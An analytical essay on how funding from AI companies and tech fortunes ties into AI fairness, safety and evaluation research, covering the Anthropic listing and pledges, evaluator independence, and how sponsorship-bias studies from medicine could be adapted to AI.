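The FAccT community is divided over corporate sponsorship. For *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) ran an online poll after the 2025 conference in which 128 people took part. Of those who voted on whether big corporations should stop sponsoring FAccT, 34% agreed, 43% disagreed and the rest passed. On a proposal to reduce reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, 72% were against. In 2022 that support cost $190,000 in travel and accessibility grants, more than registration brought in. The participants were self-selected and amounted to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main Slack channel, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the community's opinion.

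### The independent institutes

Dates matter even more for the institutes. Under a rule like Grey Hoodie's, which has no time limit, Data & Society would always have a tie to Microsoft, but someone counting only current grants would find no tie after 2017. The founder's job at Microsoft was a separate tie, which mattered less for institute researchers who never dealt with the company.

Someone who counts only company grants would find none at AI Now or among DAIR's first funders. They would find industry ties at both if they also counted founders' employers and the sources of donors' wealth. Meredith Whittaker was still working at Google when she co-founded AI Now, and the Kapor Center's money for DAIR came from a software fortune.

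The ethics centre at Munich had the closest tie, since Facebook paid to start it. A founding gift can still matter after the last instalment, particularly if the centre hopes for another gift. Judging how much it matters now would require knowing when the payments ended, what share of the budget they covered and who has funded the centre since.

Company money can also reach researchers through another funder. For example, Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded a fairness programme. A professor with a grant from it may list only the government agency on a CV, so a count based on CVs could miss Amazon's contribution.

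In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. The MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network lead it, so some of this money, like Luminate's, originally came from eBay. An institute that relied on this money would have no direct tie to an AI company, but it would have to please a small group of funders.

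## How to trace AI wealth in safety research and evaluation

Existential-risk research relies mainly on technology fortunes, so a search of CVs and sponsor lists would miss many of its ties to AI companies. Those records list a foundation's grant under the foundation's name, even if its donors own shares in the companies the researchers study.

### From a grant to OpenAI to shares in Anthropic

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, agreed to give OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement and stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

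Few conflicts of interest are much closer than this, and Open Philanthropy deserves some credit for publishing it. But the money went to the company rather than coming from it, as it would in an industry tie, so the grant gave OpenAI no direct hold over safety researchers. The more likely problem is that a grantmaker that helped build a company may find it awkward to fund people who think the company should not exist.

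The personal ties outlasted the grant. The Amodeis led the seven people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its safety policy, as Transformer reports.

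In 2022, Gebru pointed to the Anthropic stakes held by Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its administrators sold the stake to repay customers, for $884 million according to Fortune, so no researcher now depends on those shares. Tallinn seems to have kept at least some of his stake, since *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among the early investors who could profit from a stock-market listing.

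Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. His shares matter most because he and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund more safety research than any other individual donors.

### How much of the field one couple funds

Coefficient Giving has itself called its share of the field's philanthropic funding concentrated. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* page estimates the couple's grants for AI safety at $63.6 million in 2024, about 60% of all external funding. That implies a total of roughly $106 million, with about $42 million from all other funders.

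This is a rough estimate from a wiki, and some of the page's other numbers are inconsistent. According to the page, about $336 million, or 12% of the couple's giving, has gone to AI safety, but 12% of the $4 billion it lists as their total giving would be $480 million. One of the figures may be out of date, or they may cover different years.

The choice of total matters as much here as it did for FAccT's sponsorship. "External" funding presumably excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. If those teams cost $100 million in 2024, an invented figure, the couple would account for 31% of all safety spending, compared with 60% of external funding. The share of external funding is more useful for judging how many other funders a non-profit could turn to, and the share of all spending for judging who influences the research as a whole.

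Neither share shows how much a particular institute depends on the couple. Longterm Wiki says they have given more than $20 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more than $15 million to Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, and more than $10 million to METR. Measuring dependence would also require each institute's budget.

Safety is also a minor part of what the couple fund. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety since 2014. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, puts the couple's own donations at just over $4 billion, including more than $600 million in 2025. Other donors don't explain the difference, since Coefficient Giving had raised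 only about $300 million from them for global health by March 2026. The $8 billion may include promises as well as payments. For example, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, four times its valuation in February. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes the charitable plans that depend on Anthropic's shares. The table values those shares at the offer price. For the staff gifts and the company's match, it scales down a TechCrunch estimate that assumed $95 a share.

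| Source of the gift | Value at $83 a share | Whose shares | When large gifts could begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | The co-founders' | Between spring and late 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company's | No timetable |
| Company match for staff gifts | $46 billion | The company's | As staff make their gifts |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | The employees' | Spring 2027 for most |

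The co-founders' pledge is fourteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014, but the pledge is a promise of shares, while Coefficient Giving's total is grants already made. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they are not legally binding. The co-founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients. They agreed not to sell their shares for up to a year, though they may be able to sell some after about 180 days.

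The pledge's value depends on the share price. Shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 two trading days later. Nolan reported that by 28 November Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, measured the same way as the $1.5 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

Much of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. The charities preparing for it include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one co-founder will give to a government savings programme for children. But AI safety is such a small field that even a small share of the pledge would greatly increase its funding. One per cent of $112 billion is about ten times Longterm Wiki's implied total for 2024.

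Anthropic's match on staff donations makes it harder to separate an employee's gift from the company's. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 million in stock, Anthropic adds $3 million, or three-quarters of the $4 million total. Across all staff, the company's part would be about 70%. An evaluator that refuses company money but accepts gifts from staff has to decide how to handle the match.

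Donor-advised funds make these gifts harder to trace. A donor puts shares or cash into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The recipient's financial statements may name only the charity that runs the fund. No law sets a minimum annual payout, so Anthropic shares could stay in a fund for years while their value rises and falls with the company's.

Giving away equity would not reduce the co-founders' control of the company either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share, held by a company the co-founders organised, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The share pays nothing, so the founders can donate most of their wealth and keep those votes. A separate trust, meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. A co-founder who kept the pledge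 would have less money at stake in a critical safety report but would still help run the company.

The Public Benefit Fund is closer to an ordinary corporate foundation. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company chose a wholly owned limited liability company over a conventional charity to have more freedom in how it gives. It mentions large donations to non-profits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps workers who lose out to AI. Most of Anthropic's safety research will stay inside the company, so the fund may do little for outside safety research, but any grant it made to an evaluator would be company money.

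Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a commentary that discloses its makers build their site with Anthropic's Claude, compares the announcement with the later filing. Until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure for the fund, the board itself decides who gets the money. It may add up to 2% of the company's shares each time the price holds 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the offer price. The first such milestone would be $124.50. Anyone hoping for grants from the fund therefore has a reason to want the stock to rise. The announcement rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the filing does not repeat the promise. (Anthropic makes its political donations separately.)

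### The OpenAI Foundation

*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. That is more than the Anthropic co-founders' pledge at the offer price and sixteen times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. The $130 billion figure may be out of date, because it implies a total value of $500 billion for OpenAI, which was its valuation in October 2025.

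The foundation already owns its shares, so its wealth doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But like Anthropic's founders, it can't spend all its wealth this year. To raise cash from its $130 billion in shares, it has to sell them, borrow against them or wait for dividends, and a large sale could lower the price of the rest. In October 2025 OpenAI said the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", but gave no date for spending it all. Evaluators might qualify for the AI resilience money, though most of the wealth could go to medicine.

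The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. An evaluator with a grant from the foundation would be funded by the body that controls the company it is testing. That is a closer tie than a gift from an Anthropic employee who has no say in how the company is run. The foundation might welcome a harsh report, since its duty is to its mission, but the report could also reduce the value of its main asset.

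Wealth from the two companies' shares may soon far exceed the field's older sources of money. Pollard cites a rough estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. By comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025.

### What a map of ties can show

Nine days after the listing, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman published an interactive map of connections among AI companies, effective altruist charities and evaluators. He was responding to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, on "embedded" evaluators, who work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work in nuclear plants. The letter said that companies should rely on meaningfully independent evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman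 (2026) doubts that most of the Forum's members qualify.

He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, Amodei's former adviser at OpenAI, runs Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Hedley has also worked at a Georgetown research centre funded by effective altruists and at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on AI safety.

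Readers can check each of these links against the sources Bak-Coleman provides. (He used AI extensively to build the map and asks readers to report mistakes.) But a grant that is up for renewal and a job someone left eight years ago look equally important when drawn as lines on the same map.

People in a small field will also have many ties to one another even if nobody has conspired. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the Forum's twelve members employs 30 people and that each person has had three previous jobs. That makes 1,080 past jobs in a field with perhaps a few dozen main employers. It would be surprising if any evaluator had no former colleague at an AI company or an effective altruist charity. To show that the ties matter, someone would have to compare evaluators inside the network with similar ones outside it, ideally when both have evaluated the same model. Bak-Coleman names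 the Center for Democracy & Technology as an exception to the pattern, but that group has long taken donations from technology companies, so it is not a clean comparison either.

The map also doesn't show which way any bias runs. An effective altruist donor who owns AI shares has a financial reason to prefer reassuring reports, but may also believe that AI could kill everyone and so have a reason to fund people who expect alarming ones. An evaluator might therefore be too lenient with a company, too frightened of its product, or both in different reports.

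Guidelight shows how little a career history predicts. Its other co-founder, Steven Adler, also used to work at OpenAI. He told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a network that protects Anthropic. But Anthropic is OpenAI's main rival, so a hostile reader could cite Adler's time at OpenAI as a motive for the criticism.

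Bak-Coleman expects the objection that individuals have sold their shares or changed their minds, and he answers that his argument is about structure and public trust. His test, borrowed from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and evaluators called "Cleaner Futures".

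Most people would distrust those evaluators, and it is fair to hold AI evaluators to the same standard. This part of the argument doesn't require proof that anyone distorted a finding, because an inspector the public doesn't believe is of limited use, however honest. But the oil example is persuasive partly because it omits details that an outsider applying METR's test would consider, such as whether the charity's founders still owned oil shares, how much of the evaluator's budget they supplied, and whether they were publicly asking oil companies to stop drilling. A survey could give people those details and measure how much their trust changed.

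### Where the Moskovitz stake went

Bak-Coleman expects a reply about transferred shares, which applies above all to Moskovitz and Tuna. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report in which the couple's spokesman said they moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. He declined to name the non-profit.

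If the account is accurate, the couple can no longer keep the gains, which answers the charge that they fund safety research to make themselves richer. Moskovitz has also criticised the company, telling the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

But the transfer may have moved the conflict of interest rather than ended it. A non-profit that holds the shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. If it also funds safety research, its grantees have an indirect interest in the share price that they did not have when the stake was a private investment. If it has nothing to do with AI, or has already sold the shares, the conflict largely disappears. Judging this therefore requires the non-profit's name, which is missing.

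Kevin Bass, a hostile critic of Anthropic, claimed in a social media post that the stake is held by the Good Ventures Foundation, makes up most of its portfolio and had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion (Bass, 2026). Nobody has confirmed this. If he is right, the stake equals about twelve years of the couple's giving at its 2025 rate, and Coefficient Giving's main source of money depends heavily on one AI company. American private foundations must list their investments in public tax returns, so if one holds the stake, its returns for 2025 and later years should list it. Other kinds of non-profit disclose less.

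Bass goes much further and says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". That doesn't follow even if he is right about the shares. METR refuses money from AI companies, and a grant from a foundation that owns a company's stock is not a salary from that company. He also argues that METR can't let Anthropic fail. That would be true only if METR depended on this foundation for much of its budget and no other donor were ready to replace it. Readers could check the first condition in METR's accounts, but his post offers no evidence for the second.

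### When staff fund their employer's overseers

The coming gifts from Anthropic's staff raise a more direct problem than the stake held by Moskovitz, an outside investor, because some employees may fund the people who check their work. Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Soon afterwards, according to Transformer, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A cash gift from an employee might not count as a financial interest under the policy, but a gift of Anthropic shares surely would, at least until the reviewer sold them.

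Effective altruists were arguing about this by March 2026. According to the fullest version of the argument, many of them took jobs at AI companies because the movement had made AI safety a top priority, and their shares then made them rich. They will now give through charities and advisers that the movement built, and some of the recipients will evaluate those companies. Even without instructions, donors who believe in Anthropic's approach will naturally prefer groups whose work helps the company, such as evaluators whose tests feed into its safety policy, over groups that want to shut it down.

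This is what Holman and Bruner call industrial selection, with donors in place of a drug company. The weakest part of the argument is that it requires donors to agree enough to tilt the field. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, some of whom dislike its policies, and some may fund its critics. The reply is that the employees share an employer, friends and a financial interest, and often take advice from the same few organisations.

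Who advises the donors could matter more than how many there are. Transformer expects Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and two smaller groups to guide much of the giving. (Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, and Longview has given money to Transformer's publisher.) If a thousand employees follow one adviser's list, the field gains only one new decision-maker, or none if the adviser is Coefficient Giving, which already funds the field. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that it may grow a lot but that he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

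Unusually for an accusation of capture, the argument came with predictions. If the concern is justified, by 2031:

1. Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant part of funding for AI safety non-profits, probably more than 40%.
2. Organisations that have recommended binding limits on the most advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or other sources outside the industry.

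The argument would be wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and safety organisations' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The 40% threshold is easy to reach. If all other funders together gave $106 million a year, as Longterm Wiki's figures imply for 2024, Anthropic money would pass 40% at about $71 million a year. That is roughly a third of 1% of the value of the shares that staff have already pledged. Even if the other funders gave $1 billion a year, the threshold would be only $667 million a year. So the first prediction could well come true without any capture. It would show that the field depended on Anthropic's shareholders, but not that this dependence had changed anyone's work.

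The second prediction is a much better test, because it concerns the groups that donors with Anthropic shares have most reason to avoid. But if one evaluator received $500 million, nearly every other organisation would fall below the average growth rate, whatever it had recommended. Comparing the median group on each side would avoid this. So would comparing groups of similar size and age, since a campaign group and a laboratory that buys computing power have very different needs. Slow growth among the critics could still reflect weak applications, which could also explain Coefficient Giving's refusal to fund Holly Elmore's group.

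METR is an awkward test case because its own rules keep out some of the new AI money. If its budget lagged behind its competitors', that would show how much funding it gives up to stay independent, but not that donors had punished it.

The conditions for refuting the argument are also too strict. Safety organisations could be entirely independent and produce damning reports, and Congress could still ignore them. The share of money from outside the industry is a fairer measure. Government institutes are growing, and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund work on AI safety and governance. Funding from these sources would have to grow very fast to keep up with donations from Anthropic's staff.

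Checking any of these predictions in 2031 will require a figure for today. Most staff can't give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so accounts for 2026 are the last chance to record the field before the money arrives. To be useful, the accounts would have to trace gifts through donor-advised funds and count the company's match separately from the employee's own shares.

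## How to test whether funding changes findings

Testing whether funding changes findings requires comparing sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same question. Even a complete record of who paid whom would not show whether the money changed any results. Medical researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s. Others have compared studies of soft drinks, mobile phones and tools that predict reoffending, but there are very few such comparisons for AI research.

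### Drug trials

The usual reference is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and four colleagues. It reviewed 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies sponsored by the manufacturer with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

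| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the sponsor's product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

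A risk ratio is the share of sponsored studies with some feature, divided by the share of independent studies with it. If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 in 100 sponsored studies did. The ratio for harms is almost useless, because its confidence interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether the sponsored studies were worse, using standard measures of "risk of bias" such as whether researchers assigned patients at random and how many patients dropped out. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on these measures, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The review concluded that there is an industry bias which the standard measures can't explain, so a reader who checked each trial against them would have missed it.

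Company-funded trials may report better results simply because companies pay for trials of drugs that really are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, after Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, it paid for trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the antidepressants and antipsychotics in the sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

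Oostrom found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker ones to compare them with, so a simple comparison mixes a funding effect with real differences between products. But the 49% gap remains among trials that compare the same two drugs. Most of it arose because some trials were never published, and it shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials to the data. The gap was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register their trials in advance, though other reforms took place at about the same time.

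*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 influential trials with industry money. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures can't show how much sponsorship matters because they include no trials without industry money.

### Drinks, phones and prediction tools

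For *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007) collected 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. Their method would suit AI research well. Two of them judged whether each article's conclusions were favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drink, without seeing who wrote or funded it. A third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions, and noted whether each sponsor would gain from good news about the drink or from bad news, as a dairy group would when funding research on soft drinks.

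*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, a commentary by Katan (2007), reports that among studies that gave people a drink or tested its effect on human tissue, none of the 16 with only industry funding reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the 19 others. Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding. The main comparison involved only 76 articles, so the 95% interval is wide, from 1.3 to 46. One of the researchers belonged to the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group that campaigns about food and drink, which makes the blinding more valuable.

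People often misread such odds ratios. Bosten and Kleinberg cite the result as "7x more likely". But if half of the independent articles were favourable, their odds would be 1 to 1. The odds for sponsored articles would be 7.6 to 1, meaning 88% would be favourable. A sponsored article would then be less than twice as likely to be favourable as an independent one.

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) applied a similar test to a technology industry, reviewing 59 laboratory studies of mobile phone radiation. Four of the 12 studies funded only by industry reported at least one statistically significant effect on the body, compared with nine of the 11 funded by public agencies or charities. The industry's studies measured more outcomes, which should have made them more likely to find an effect by chance. Adjusting for study quality, one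 measure at a time, made little difference.

But Huss and colleagues point out that the gap doesn't show which group was right. If public agencies and charities tended to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, the resulting studies may have exaggerated the effects. Likewise, a difference between company-funded and foundation-funded AI papers could come from the company's money, the foundation's or both.

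The closest evidence to AI fairness research comes from studies of tools that predict whether someone will commit another crime. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) reviewed 83 studies of nine such tools. When a tool's designer was one of the study's authors, the odds ratio used to measure its accuracy was about twice as high as in independent studies (6.2 against 3.1). None of the 25 studies by a tool's designers or translators disclosed the conflict of interest. But only ten studies involved an original designer, and the effect became statistically borderline after Singh and colleagues allowed for differences such as the age of the people assessed. It disappeared when they counted people rated as moderate risk as low risk. Designers may also have used the tools more carefully.

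A later review, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022), covered tools including COMPAS, which fairness researchers have argued about for years. It again found that studies tended to report higher accuracy when a tool's developer was an author. The review then gives OxRec as an example of a better tool, citing a study led by Fazel that developed and tested it. The review's warning about authorship bias therefore applies to that study too.

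These two reviews tested the effect of authorship, which involves pride and career interests as well as money. The similar "developer effect" in education research covers evaluations that developers paid for as well as those they ran themselves. According to a summary in Best Evidence's *Research Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), those evaluations reported substantially larger benefits than independent ones, and not simply because the programmes were better.

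### How sound studies can mislead

Oostrom's result shows how a literature can be biased even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose a company runs 20 careful trials of its product against an equally good rival, and by chance ten favour each product. If the company publishes nine of its ten favourable trials and three of the ten unfavourable ones, readers will find that 9 out of 12 trials, or 75%, favour its product. Every published trial could pass an inspection, because the bias comes from leaving out the other eight.

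Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues think something like this happens at technology companies (*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, 2025). They cite a paper by Facebook employees reporting that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. They know of no published Facebook study of a measure against hate speech that failed, although the company has presumably tried some. Outsiders can't tell whether Facebook tried other measures that failed before the one it published.

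Study design can also tilt results. When Twitter studied whether user-written notes slowed the spread of misleading posts, it counted sharing only after a note appeared. The notes did reduce sharing from that point, but most of it had already happened, so a study that counted from the start would have found a much smaller benefit.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare the statistical standards that researchers used for good and bad news about Meta. An internal study of users' well-being counted a benefit as significant if the p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) Academics working with Meta used a stricter standard when they studied possible harms to the 2020 American election. They found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. After they corrected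 for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076, so they treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

That contrast is striking, but the correction was good practice for a study with many outcomes, and different teams made the two choices. And critics of the company picked the examples. A fair test would list all of Meta's studies of benefits and harms and check whether standards generally differed between the two groups.

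Funders can also influence a field's findings without changing any study's design, by backing researchers whose methods suit them, as drug companies did with cardiologists.

### What technology researchers have measured

Bak-Coleman and several of the same colleagues followed the article with a count, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). They checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found at least one such author on 49% of the papers, but readers could have learned of a tie from only 20% of them. Among the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

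They also looked for ties among editors and reviewers, and estimated that about 80% of the papers involved at least one person with a tie. They conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be independent of industry influence. But an author's grant from Microsoft counts as a tie even if the paper is about Facebook, so 80% is an estimate of how common ties are, not of how often companies influenced the work. (West's own research centre has received money from Microsoft.) The share of papers with ties varied by topic. They did not test whether papers with ties reached findings more favourable to industry, and leave that for future work.

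Research on AI has the same gap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. But it measures how often researchers cite those papers, not whether the findings favor the companies. Bosten and Kleinberg counted authors' employers and left it to others to check whether papers with company authors present their findings differently. In his criticism of AI evaluators, Bak-Coleman links to the Cochrane review, which covers only drugs and medical devices.

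Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of research findings with and without company funding in AI fairness or AI safety. People who say company money biases results in these fields rely on individual cases and analogies with other industries, and people who deny it have no better evidence.

### Designing the missing study

Fairness research is the easier place to begin because a company's interests are often clear. A company wants an outside audit of its hiring software to find that the software treats applicants fairly, and a company that funds a test of a technique for reducing bias would probably like the technique to succeed.

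The sample should include every relevant paper from FAccT and several similar conferences over a fixed period, say 2018 to 2025. Including only famous papers would skew the sample, since papers with industry ties attract more attention. The researchers would also need to look for work that never reached a conference, because that is where Oostrom found most of the bias in drug trials. AI has no equivalent of medical trial registers, but the researchers could partly make up for this by using public lists of grants to check whether each funded project produced a paper.

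Researchers should write down what counts as "favourable" before reading any papers. They could count a finding as favourable if it would help the company sell a product, defend it from criticism or avoid a restriction on it. Someone else should then remove the authors' names, employers and acknowledgements from each paper and replace the product's name with a label such as "Product A", before two coders apply the rule separately. The coders should judge the results and the conclusions separately, because Lundh and colleagues found that the two agreed less often in sponsored studies. Coders would still recognise some famous audits, so they could flag those papers and the researchers could repeat the analysis without them.

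A second person should code the funding ties without seeing the findings, recording the company, the type of tie, its date and, where possible, its size. A grant for the paper itself should be coded separately from an author's old internship. Money from a competitor should also be coded separately, because Google has no obvious reason to want a favorable verdict on Amazon's software. Papers that don't mention funding need their own category. There may be many, because the main association for language-processing research doesn't require a conflict-of-interest statement, according to Bosten and Kleinberg.

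Hidden ties would make any funding effect look smaller. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors. Suppose 75% of funded papers and 60% of unfunded papers are favourable, a ratio of 1.25. If a third of the papers in the "unfunded" group actually had company money, 65% of that group would be favourable and the ratio would drop to 1.15.

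The researchers would also have to allow for other differences between the two groups, such as topic, year, method, study size and type of system. The authors' earlier views matter too, because a company may choose people who already agree with it. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing the same researchers before and after they join a company, which would help to show whether their views changed or the company chose them for views they already held.

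### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The researchers find 80 papers with company funding, of which 60 (75%) are favourable. Of 160 papers without it, 96 (60%) are favourable. The risk ratio is 0.75/0.60, or 1.25.

The researchers calculate a 95% interval using the logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/60 − 1/80 + 1/96 − 1/160), or about 0.091. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from 1.05 to 1.49. Since this excludes 1, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. A newspaper could report that company money makes AI research 25% more likely to please companies.

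The researchers then separate papers that propose a method for reducing bias from audits of real products.

| Type of paper | Company-funded, favourable | Others, favourable | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 56 of 70 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.17 |
| Product audits | 4 of 10 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 1.00 | 0.45 to 2.24 |
| All papers | 60 of 80 (75%) | 96 of 160 (60%) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.49 |

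The gap between company-funded papers and the others has disappeared. Method papers are usually favourable whoever funds them, perhaps because people seldom publish a method that failed, and they make up seven-eighths of the company-funded papers but only half of the others. In this example, funding is associated with the choice of topic, but not with the result once topic is taken into account.

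The companies' money may still have changed the field by leading researchers to write about methods instead of auditing products. An analysis that holds the topic fixed will hide that change, so the researchers should report both ratios. The 1.25 ratio reflects what someone reading the whole literature would see, while the 1.00 ratio is a better guide to whether funding altered the answer to a given question.

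The result for audits is also much weaker than it looks, because it depends on ten funded papers and the interval is wide enough to include a doubling of favourable findings. Yet audits are where a company has most to lose and where a funding effect would do most damage. The researchers would need about 97 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in favourable findings from 40% to 60%. There may not be that many company-funded audits.

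### Why extinction risk is harder

People disagree about which findings on extinction risk are favourable to the funder. A warning of catastrophe may advertise AI companies' products or invite regulation of them. Anyone who classifies such a finding as favourable or unfavourable therefore takes a side in the dispute that the study is supposed to inform.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 papers funded by a large foundation conclude that the risk is high, compared with 40 of 100 other papers. If alarm is good for AI companies, the foundation's papers are 1.5 times as likely as the others to reach a conclusion that helps the companies. If reassurance is good for them, the foundation's papers are only 0.67 times as likely (40/60) to do so. The researchers could publish the results under both assumptions, but they couldn't tell from the data which was right.

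A donor who owns AI shares but fears extinction could also welcome either conclusion. Lesser and colleagues argue that scientists' personal biases tend to cancel out in a large group, while financial interests all bias findings in the same direction. Their argument is less reassuring in a field where one couple supplies so much of the money, because the couple's beliefs could bias findings as consistently as a company's interest in profit does.

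Accuracy is also harder to check. A large trial eventually showed that the heart drugs were killing people, but we can't wait to find out whether AI causes human extinction before judging which papers were biased.

Narrower questions in safety research avoid some of these problems. A company that pays an evaluator to test whether its model deceives people or resists misuse would normally prefer the model to pass. Researchers could copy Oostrom's method by comparing reports on the same version of a model from evaluators with different funders. The evaluators would need equal access, because a team that can inspect a model's internal workings may find faults that others miss. They would also have to register each test before running it, so that others could notice if a report was missing.

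## How to test whether funding changes the questions asked

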